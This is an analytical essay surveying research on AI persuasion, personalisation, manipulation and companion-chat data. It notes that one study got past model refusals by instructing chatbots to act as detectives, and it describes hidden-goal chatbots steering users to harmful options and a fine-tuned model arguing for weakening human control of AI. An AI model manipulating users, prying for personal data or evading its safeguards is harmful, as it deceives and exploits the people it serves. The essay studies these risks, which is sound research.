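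### What could replace belief-change labels

Companion logs normally include engagement signals but no labels showing whether the user's beliefs changed. Owen, for example, isn't asked to rate his views from 0 to 100 before and after he talks about his daughter. A company that wanted to train a model for influence would have to use other data it records.

| Possible label | What it captures | Main weakness |
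|---|---|---|
| Subscription renewal | Whether Owen keeps paying | It follows months of chat, so it is hard to link to any reply, and he may simply have forgotten to cancel |
| Purchase after a recommendation | A real action with a date and a price | He may have planned to buy the item anyway |
| Advice followed | A change in what he does, sometimes with his earlier refusal also in the log | The company usually knows only if he mentions it, and he may say so to please the chatbot |
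| A stated change of mind | Something close to a belief-change label | It is probably rare, and people also agree out of politeness |

Renewal is the weakest substitute. It is evidence of attachment to the service, but almost none that the chatbot changed Owen's mind on another subject. A purchase is a much better measure if the aim is to sell things. Whether Owen followed advice is the most relevant to personal influence, and a language model could search the logs for it. If he refuses to see a doctor in March and mentions an appointment in May, the log contains both his starting position and the change.

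However, whether people act on a request is a poor guide to whether their opinions have changed. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to support real petitions and charities. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation increased the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was only 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment.

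A reward model trained on purchases might therefore learn little about changing beliefs. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who wants sales, donations or votes could train directly on those actions. The petition experiments suggest that such training might add little, though, since the best strategy beat the worst by only 7.5 points. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues think the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all, which companion services have already done.

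All these substitutes lack a control group. Owen may make an appointment after a warm conversation because his pain got worse or his sister insisted. A reward model could learn that warm conversations come before appointments and choose warm replies, whether or not they help. The company can reduce this problem by randomly varying the chatbot's replies and comparing what users do next, much as Chai randomly assigned users to different reward models.

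A company could also have its chatbot ask Owen how likely he is to see a doctor, from 0 to 100, at the start and end of a conversation. Hackenburg's reward model used 56,283 conversations. A service with 20 million monthly users, about the size of Character.AI, could collect that many by questioning fewer than 0.3% of its users in one conversation each. Companies don't currently record belief-change labels, but they could start quickly.

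### Training against simulated listeners

Developers can also avoid collecting labels from people by having a second language model play the listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this method to train a three-billion-weight Llama model to persuade listeners. The listener had one of seven positions on a claim, from strong opposition to strong support, and the persuader received a reward for moving it towards support. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the persuader's weights to make rewarded messages more likely.

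Training increased the listener's average shift over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 positions. The persuader also improved against two listeners it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one model. But the choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before training, the persuader moved one of the new listeners by 1.34 positions, over six times as far as it moved the listener used in training.

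A reward at the end of a conversation gives little indication of which message worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, therefore measured the simulated listener's attitude after every turn. They gave each listener a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of pressure or a belief tied to its identity. After each reply, they put three yes-or-no questions to a temporary copy of the listener, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. The listener's attitude *B* is the average, over the three questions, of the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The reward for turn *t* is half the change in attitude:

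*r*ₜ = (*B*ₜ − *B*ₜ₋₁) / 2

If the probability of "yes" rises from 40% to 60% on all three questions, and "no" falls from 60% to 40%, *B* goes from −0.2 to 0.2 and the reward is 0.2. The persuader also earned a reward for the final outcome, so that it would not keep making the listener feel better without ever asking for a decision.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on 120 new scenarios, including health, money and personal relationships. It won full agreement in 52.5% of them, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward. Reactions recorded at every turn evidently helped with training. Companion logs also contain such reactions, but in the user's own words and without a numerical score.

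Neither experiment shows that the trained models are better at persuading people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with real ones and finds that ordinary language models fail to reproduce how people's beliefs change during a conversation, scoring 64 for human-likeness against 80 for a human reference. A simulated listener built on an explicit model of belief updating scored 81, so the ordinary models' weakness may be temporary.

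Training against more realistic listeners may also produce better persuaders. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares models trained to persuade perfectly rational listeners with models trained on a mixture of listeners who update their beliefs in different ways. For two of the three models, training on the mixture produced clearly better persuaders when they were tested against a realistic range of simulated listeners.

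Intimate conversations could be useful for training a persuader even without labels, because they show how people resist, hesitate and change their minds when something matters to them. A company could fine-tune a simulated listener on its users' side of the conversations, then train a persuader against it. This is an inference from how the methods work. Cheng and You used public debates and Liu and colleagues used invented scenarios, so neither study tested what intimate conversations would add.

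### Persuading without being told to

The experiments so far concern efficacy, or how much a model changes what people believe or do, but training can also affect how often a model tries to persuade. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on arguments about harmless topics, after removing all the deliberately deceptive ones. They gave the model no instructions to persuade anyone. They then had a simulated user express doubt about various claims, and another language model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user.

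The share of replies that argued for the claim rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories, from 25% to 33% on claims about weakening human control of AI, and from zero to 4% on plainly harmful claims. In one example, a user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the fine-tuned model replied that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

This bears on the fourth premise, that an ability learned for one purpose carries over to others. A company might train a companion to persuade people to sleep more or call a friend, and find that it also argues for positions nobody chose. But Chang and colleagues tested one small model, measured attempts at persuasion rather than success, and did not check the automated judge against human ratings. They also had no comparison model fine-tuned on neutral text. The training examples all took one side of an issue, so the model may have learned a one-sided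 style of writing more than a general tendency to persuade.

### The missing experiment

No study found so far has trained copies of the same model with and without intimate conversations and compared how much they change real people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested their models on people, but their training data came from political discussions between strangers and chatbots. Chai trained its models on real companion conversations, but measured only whether users stayed and came back.

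A convincing experiment would need at least three copies of one model. Researchers would leave the first as it is, train the second on ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes or homework, and train the third on the same number of intimate conversations of similar length. Both sets of conversations would need the same kind of label. New participants would then talk about personal decisions as well as politics with a randomly chosen copy that has no profile of them. The researchers would record the participants' opinions and actions.

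The copy trained on ordinary conversations is essential, because fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to the subject of the text. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that two models trained on neutral first-person reactions became less likely to suggest seeking help to users in distress, by 33 and 23 percentage points. The researchers could tell that the cause was learning to speak as a person only because they had included a neutral version. Users' messages in companion logs are also mostly in the first person, so without such a comparison this side effect could look like something the model had learned from what people confided.

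If the copy trained on intimate conversations persuaded people better than the copy trained on ordinary ones, this would be direct evidence that intimate material makes a model more persuasive, even with strangers. The difference could well be smaller than the 2.3 points that Hackenburg's reward model added, so the experiment would need very many participants. If the two copies did equally well, the concern about model weights would be much weaker.

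## Whether knowing a person makes a model more persuasive

A model could draw on Owen's user profile when talking to Owen, even if training on intimate conversations gave it no advantage with strangers. It might work out his weak points, or get him to reveal more of them, without becoming any better at changing his mind. Experiments show that models can infer personal information and get people to reveal it, but the evidence that this information makes models more persuasive is mixed.

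### Inferring personality from a conversation

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot running on GPT-4. The chatbot had one of three instructions: to secretly assess the user's personality, to get to know the user, or to be a helpful assistant. Afterwards, GPT-4 used the transcript to score the person on the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The researchers compared these scores with the person's own answers to a 60-item questionnaire.

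| Chatbot's instruction | Average correlation with the questionnaire | Chance of ranking two random users correctly on a trait |
|---|---|---|
| Assess personality covertly | 0.44 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |

The last column makes each correlation *r* easier to interpret by converting it with the formula 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which assumes that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4's impressions were better than chance but often wrong, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot had asked revealing questions. Users found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the conversation meant only to get to know them.

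Personality scores are a rough proxy for what a companion service could know about a user. Owen has told the chatbot that he is afraid of being forgotten, so the model does not need to infer it. Inference matters more for new users and for things people never mention. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt persuasive dialogues to a particular client, found that models did better when they were given the client's profile. Without it, they fell short mainly because they had trouble inferring the profile accurately from the conversation. Companion users make much of that inference unnecessary by describing themselves.

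### Drawing out disclosures

A chatbot can also steer people into revealing more. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots built on three open models. Written instructions alone determined how each one behaved:

- Ordinary chatbots just chatted.
- Direct chatbots asked for personal information in every reply.
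- Helpful chatbots dealt with the user's request before asking.
- Sympathetic chatbots also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The models refused to collect personal data when simply told to, so the researchers instructed them to act as investigators or detectives building a profile, which got around the refusals.

The direct and helpful chatbots obtained the most personal details. The sympathetic ones obtained fewer, but far more than the ordinary ones, which obtained almost none. Over 90% of people who talked to a prying chatbot disclosed something, compared with 24% when the researchers instead offered a form before the chat and promised a more personalised experience in return.

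Zhan and colleagues nevertheless consider the sympathetic strategy the most effective, because people noticed so little risk. They trusted the sympathetic chatbots about as much as the ordinary ones and lied to them less. The researchers could confirm that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or helpful chatbot and four to a sympathetic one.

Most of what people disclosed was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country, and each person had only one conversation. But a companion service offers sympathy as its product, so it can collect honest answers without being instructed to pry, and it has months to do so.

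### Whether tailoring changes minds

Studies conflict on whether a model is more persuasive when it has personal information about someone. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 write advertisements and appeals for people with particular traits. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had GPT-4 debate people in short online exchanges. Hackenburg and colleagues included personalisation in their large experiments on political persuasion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had an assistant argue against expert advice about a flood barrier. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had an assistant discuss shares with investors.

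| Study | What the model received about the person | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One trait to write for, such as being reserved and quiet | In the first experiments, people preferred advertisements matched to them on three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics | About 49% higher odds of greater agreement with GPT-4 |
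| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting opinion and written reasons; in some versions, also nine demographic and political details | +0.43 pp on average, and never above 1 pp |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or field of study, and hobbies | About 7 points less persuasive in a neutral tone; no detectable effect on decisions |
| Rahman and colleagues | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and values | 59.2% changed their ranking of the shares, compared with 35.0% |

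These studies measured different things. In their first experiment, Matz and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of iPhone advertisements, one written for each end of a personality trait, and asked which was more effective. Extraverts tended to choose the advertisement written for extraverts. In a second experiment, this preference persisted when people knew that an AI had tailored the text to personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* similarly reports that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their own level of openness. But people can prefer a message without changing their minds, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats the two as separate outcomes. It cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

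Salvi and colleagues found that people who debated GPT-4 when it was given personal information about them had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated another human. This figure combines the effect of the information with the effect of facing GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the information itself raised the odds by about 49%. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak (*P* = 0.04), with 150 debates in each group. Participants also had to argue for a randomly assigned side, unlike in most conversations.

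Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of personalisation much more precisely. They tried putting information about the person in the model's instructions, fine-tuning on personalised conversations, and using a reward model that took personal details into account. All three methods had similarly small effects, averaging about a twentieth of the effect of telling a model to be as persuasive as possible.

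This estimate covers only the effect of giving the model information about a person before the conversation. A model without a profile could still respond to what the person said about the issue during the chat, and these participants sent about seven messages on average. The experiments therefore show that advance information made the model little more persuasive in political discussions, but not that knowledge of a person is useless.

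Some earlier evidence for personalisation also lacked the right comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments in which personalisation looked like the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group that received untailored replies, they found no significant difference between that group and the one that received personalised replies.

### Personal facts that matter to the decision

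Yazan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from Rahman and colleagues, although both teams used GPT-5.4 and had it refer openly to the person's life while keeping the underlying case the same.

In the flood-barrier experiment, 407 people in the UK read that experts wanted to set aside money for risks to the project. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the dangers. The tailored version said it would base its explanations on the person's background, then used analogies from their job or hobbies. Tailoring made the assistant about 7 points worse at lowering confidence in the experts, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis. An assistant that was both warm and tailored did about as well as a plain, neutral one.

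Yazan and colleagues suggest that the tailoring may have revealed an intention to persuade, or diluted the arguments with irrelevant analogies. The tailoring made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

Rahman and colleagues had 240 American investors rank three pharmaceutical shares, using real market data with the company names removed. An assistant then argued for a ranking the researchers had set in advance, and the investors ranked the shares again. In the tailored version, every reply connected the argument to a fact about the investor, such as their income or stage of life. Investors who received these replies closed about 56% of the average gap between their first ranking and the assistant's, compared with 37% without tailoring. Adapting the assistant's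 tone to the investor's personality had no reliable effect.

The investors who received tailored arguments felt that the assistant had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as more trustworthy or more likely to be right. Their stated likelihood of investing in each share moved towards the assistant's view by the same amount with or without tailoring, so the extra influence may have been shallow.

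The results may conflict because the personal information was more relevant to the decision in some experiments than in others. Income and stage of life are good reasons to prefer one investment over another, whereas someone's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. This would also help explain the small effect in political discussions. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the stakes and the type of participant, so the explanation needs testing. If it is right, intimate knowledge would be most useful for influencing personal decisions, such as whether Owen sees a doctor.

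A model can state only accurate, relevant facts and still give the false impression that its advice follows from a person's circumstances. In the investment experiment, the researchers rotated the assistant through all six possible rankings, regardless of who the investor was. An investor might hear that a share suited her age and income and assume the advice was chosen for her. If she had been assigned the reverse ranking, the model would have looked in the same details for reasons to recommend the opposite.

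### Hidden goals

The aim a company gives its chatbot may matter more than the resources the chatbot can draw on. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine either deciding on a purchase or facing an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each person rated one sensible option and three harmful ones, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

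The paper compared three versions of GPT-4o: one meant to help, one with a hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and one with the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful version, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone and 41.5% with the added tactics. In the purchase scenarios, they switched in about 60% of cases with either manipulative version. The paper gives two figures for the helpful version, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

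Most people found the manipulative versions helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten mentioned any sign of a hidden motive.

The list of tactics may have added so little because GPT-4o had already learned such tactics from public text. This counts against the idea that a model needs intimate conversations to become manipulative. But besides its goal, the version without the list had instructions to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities. All three versions, including the helpful one, received the user's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment cannot show how much those scores contributed.

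Personal information can also help a company choose whom to approach. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues found signs that less experienced investors were easier to sway. A company could use its profiles to identify such people and give them all the same message. Experiments that compare tailored with untailored messages would not measure this advantage, because they assign people to groups at random.

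### Attachment as a separate route

A companion might also gain influence because people feel close to it, regardless of what it has stored about them. Two longer trials help separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of stored information.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and character.

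As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot, became more willing to accept its advice, and described their conversations as increasingly intimate. Closeness and self-reported disclosure rose by similar amounts in all three groups, so repeated contact seems to have mattered more than personal information. But every group used a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from taking part in a study about relationships.

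Memory may have had subtler effects. The number of personal details in messages rose faster among people whose chatbot remembered them. At the end of the study, they also accepted slightly more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions in a creative task, though no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses and need confirmation.

After the first session, both groups with personalised chatbots were less willing to follow advice than the group without personalisation. The chatbot with memory had no stored information yet, so memory cannot explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalise may have caused the reluctance, perhaps because they made the chatbot seem presumptuous. The group with questionnaire profiles largely caught up over the following days.

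The trial also found that after five days, people whose chatbot had no personal information, or remembered only their conversations, were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not show the same decline for friends and experts. A person who consults fewer people has fewer chances to hear that a chatbot's advice is bad.

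In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. They recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional topics, and others politics. Some of the chatbots could draw on previous conversations.

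The researchers controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it generates text. If *h* is the model's internal state and *v* is the pattern for relationship-seeking, the altered state is *h* + λ*v*. Changing λ let the researchers vary this one characteristic in measured steps. With λ at 1, the chatbot was very warm, talked about its supposed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. With λ at −1, it was cold and formal.

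| Outcome on a 0–100 scale | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Relying on the chatbot, including acting on its advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |

Relationship-seeking chatbots also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting, and the most affectionate chatbot put people off.

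The subject of the conversation had a larger effect on disclosure and reliance than the chatbot's manner. The difference in disclosure between emotional and political conversations more than doubled over the month, from 4.2 to 9.3 points. The reliance figures need some caution, because people can act on advice about a friend much more easily than on a discussion of government policy.

Access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, even though people clearly noticed it. Relationship-seeking chatbots seemed 13.2 points more personalised even when they remembered nothing. A warm manner can apparently make people feel known even when a chatbot has stored nothing about them. Limiting what a companion remembers would therefore protect users' privacy without necessarily preventing attachment.

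Becoming attached to a chatbot is different from being persuaded by it. The trial found one change in belief. After a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, though a single conversation had no detectable effect. This shift is poor evidence that attached users would also accept the chatbot's views on money or medicine, because its displays of emotion bear directly on whether AI is conscious. Testing whether they would accept those views would require giving the same argument to attached and unattached users.

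### What months of confidences might change

All these experiments are limited because the models mostly had demographic details, short questionnaires or a few weeks of conversation, and the participants were paid volunteers. Companion services may have months of confidences from someone who sought them out. A similar limit may apply to Hackenburg and Margetts's earlier finding that demographic tailoring did not make political messages more persuasive. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) describes it as a possible lower bound, since better models or different methods might find an effect.

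Long conversations contain information about how the person responded to earlier attempts at persuasion, which none of the questionnaires captured. *MERIT* (2026) proposes a memory for chatbots that sell insurance over a series of conversations. It stores summaries of what was said, estimates of how close the customer is to committing, a record of which tactics worked at each turn, and the history of concessions. A similar profile of Owen might record that he dismisses health statistics but writes more when the chatbot mentions his daughter. This gives much more direct guidance on how to persuade him than his age and job would.

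Months of use could also change how he reacts to personal references. "Let me explain it based on your background" would sound strange coming from an unfamiliar assistant, but a companion that mentions his daughter is continuing a conversation he began.

There are equally good reasons to think the experiments overstate a companion's influence. Participants have nothing at stake when they rank unnamed shares or vote on an imaginary flood budget, so they may change their minds easily. Owen's reluctance to see a doctor is probably harder to change. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, personalised GPT-4's advantage over human opponents was no longer statistically significant when people held strong opinions on the topic. Sabour and colleagues found that people were harder to push into harmful choices in emotional scenarios than in purchases, even though the problems were imaginary.

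More information may also bring diminishing returns. If Owen says in one message why he is avoiding the doctor, the model already has the most useful fact, and four months of logs might add little. Old details could even make the model less persuasive, as irrelevant ones may have done in the flood-barrier experiment. Familiarity also doesn't always deepen over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sense of being understood fell by an average of 1.7 points a week.

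On current evidence, personal information adds little to persuasion on public issues but may add considerably more when it bears on a personal decision. The evidence on personal decisions comes mainly from one experiment with 240 investors. A companion service could test the effect on consenting long-term users by having the chatbot encourage all of them to do something beneficial, such as booking an overdue check-up, while switching off its access to the history of a randomly chosen group. Both groups would have the same relationship with the chatbot, so comparing how many people in each kept an appointment would show how much the stored personal information added.

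## How the insight could reach influence operations and fraud

A companion service that wants to influence Owen can use its own records. A fraudster, a political campaign or a foreign intelligence service would first have to obtain those records or a model trained on them. The records or model would also have to work for an aim the company never trained for, which is the argument's fourth premise.

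### How insight could leave a company

Conversation logs reveal the most and are easy to copy. A company can sell them, alone or with the rest of its business, as could happen in Character.AI's auction. A government with legal power over the company can demand them. Hackers can also steal them, and in 2024 one took a database from Muah.AI, a site that offers romantic and sexual companions. The database linked users' email addresses to prompts they had written, many of them sexual, so someone could have used it to blackmail them without AI.

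A break-in at a supplier can expose logs too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used its Claude models to break into a software provider and take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. A companion service that stored its logs with such a provider would be at risk no matter how careful it was. In *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a survey by Malwarebytes, which sells security software, 65% of respondents worried that their private conversations with AI could be exposed.

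Outsiders can benefit from a user profile without seeing it. In online advertising, the buyer describes an audience and the platform finds the people. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose which advertisements to show them in most countries, though it says it excludes topics such as health and sexual orientation. Advertisers benefit from these conversations without learning what anyone said. Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation*, an opinion piece, predicts that companions will make the sales pitch themselves. Its example is a companion that knows a user's hobbies and stress levels and recommends hiking boots when the user is most likely to buy. The piece suggests that a companion could promote a political candidate in the same way.

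Someone who takes over a user's companion account gets the conversations and whatever the chatbot has saved to memory. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group took over people's WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in bulk. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Those were messages between people, but such a group would presumably be interested in companion accounts too.

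Model weights would be of little use to someone targeting Owen in particular, but they could help someone who wants to influence strangers. A company can license or publish its weights, and an insider or hacker can leak them. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. Llama was a general model, but a companion model would be just as hard to recall. Chai's experiments suggest that a reward model might be especially worth taking, because the one Chai tested was small and lengthened conversations with two different chatbots.

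A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training a new model on its replies, which is called distillation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying its models. A distilled copy of a companion model would probably pick up the original's manner quite easily, but it is much less clear whether the copy would learn any skill in judging which reply suits which person.

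### Cambridge Analytica and GoLaxy

Political operators were interested in psychological profiles before companion chatbots existed. Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly through their friends' use of a personality-quiz app. The company told clients it could predict people's personalities and tailor political messages to them. Its use of the data became a scandal in 2018.

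The UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had relied mostly on standard methods and widely available technology, and that people inside the company had doubted the methods' reliability. Jacobin also calls many of the claims about the company exaggerated, but argues that AI companies will soon be able to do what Cambridge Analytica only pretended to do.

The experiments on tailoring partly support both views. People tend to prefer messages that match their personality, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, personal information barely increased a model's effect on political opinions. A short advertisement based on a guess about someone's personality is unlikely to have done much better. Companion conversations would remove the need to guess, but even an accurate profile may contain little that is relevant to how someone votes.

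The Chinese company GoLaxy, a more recent case, grew out of a research institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In August 2025, two Vanderbilt University researchers disclosed 399 pages of its internal documents, and they later published the archive (Goldstein and Benson, *The GoLaxy Documents*). The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes a method of scraping social media, building psychological profiles and generating messages aimed at individual weaknesses. The files listed dossiers on about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

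The profiles seem less intimate than this suggests. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis of the documents by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GoLaxy had 170 detailed files on Taiwanese politicians, each with a short biography and the person's party, jobs, birthplace, home, education and religion. It also held about 23 million household registration records. One project aimed to sort people in the news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and neutral ones. This would help GoLaxy decide whom to approach or attack, but someone's jobs and schools reveal little about what they fear.

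It is also uncertain how much of the system GoLaxy has used. Some of the documents are sales pitches, and companies exaggerate in those. The Vanderbilt researchers wrote in an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was already running such operations. However, Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company, and GoLaxy described creating convincing fake accounts as a bottleneck. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) describes GoLaxy as part of a large Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly at home. She reports that GoLaxy's known accounts are at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy's listed clients include a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, although Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation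 of direct government control.

GoLaxy's interest in profiles shows there would be demand for companion data. The data described in these accounts came from social media, news articles and official records.

### What covert campaigns use AI for

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of the influence operations they find on their services. Both rate the operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign has spread, from 1 to 6. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and its latest account, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, in October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that one of the October cases was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

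| Operation | What AI was mainly for | Reach | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian accounts promoting a think tank that claimed to be in Israel | Social media posts | Low Category 3; few people saw a typical post | OpenAI |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | Low Category 4, because regional news sites ran some articles | OpenAI |
| Commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia | Voter targeting, fake accounts, rewritten news | Category 2; no evidence that it reached real communities | Anthropic |
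| Russian front organisation in Latin America | Reports to the operators' superiors | Category 5 | Bot Mutiny |

The operation with the highest rating depended least on AI-written propaganda. Its Russian operators set up the Social Research Center and recruited people in Latin America to work for it. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these employees apparently did not know who was behind the centre, and that much of what it published was their own original research. The other October case was an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of invented journalists (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, 2026).

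Both campaigns relied on real people and institutions for credibility that a more persuasive model would not have given them. The think tank that claimed to be in Israel tried to do the same with less effort. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the think tank's website attributed to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Of the four cases, the Malaysian platform comes closest to the worry about profiles. Its operators used census data and millions of voter records to target people by race, religion and attitudes to royalty in all 222 constituencies, and they ran about a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts, so it seems to have had no real audience despite its detailed data on voters.

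OpenAI draws a similar conclusion from a campaign linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. Some of the campaign's AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the account seems to have mattered more than the text of the post.

These cases are an incomplete record because OpenAI and Anthropic can see only how people use the companies' own models. Anthropic also describes its cases as notable examples, not typical ones. In one Chinese operation, hundreds of staff ran thousands of fake accounts with help from AI models on their own computers. OpenAI learned of this only because someone involved had used ChatGPT to edit progress reports. An operation that ran a stolen companion model on its own machines could easily escape notice.

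### Trust-building in romance scams

Fraudsters have a more obvious use for a companion's skills. In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the work.

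The scams have three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of people and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then build trust with the rest through daily messages. Once a victim trusts them, senior staff take over and extract the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% worked on the first two stages, which consist almost entirely of text conversation.

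Scammers spend much of their early effort collecting facts that a companion service would already have. One trafficking victim described having to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. Managers then decided whether the target was worth pursuing, looking for loneliness and eagerness to connect as well as money.

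The criminals already use ordinary chatbots. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a fully automated scam. Insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for model access.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building. They recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online, and each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The volunteers believed both were human. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scam manuals but kept the conversation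 platonic.

The 22 people who finished the study trusted the AI partner more than the human partner (*P* = 0.007), and the difference was clearest in emotional trust. They also sent the AI most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

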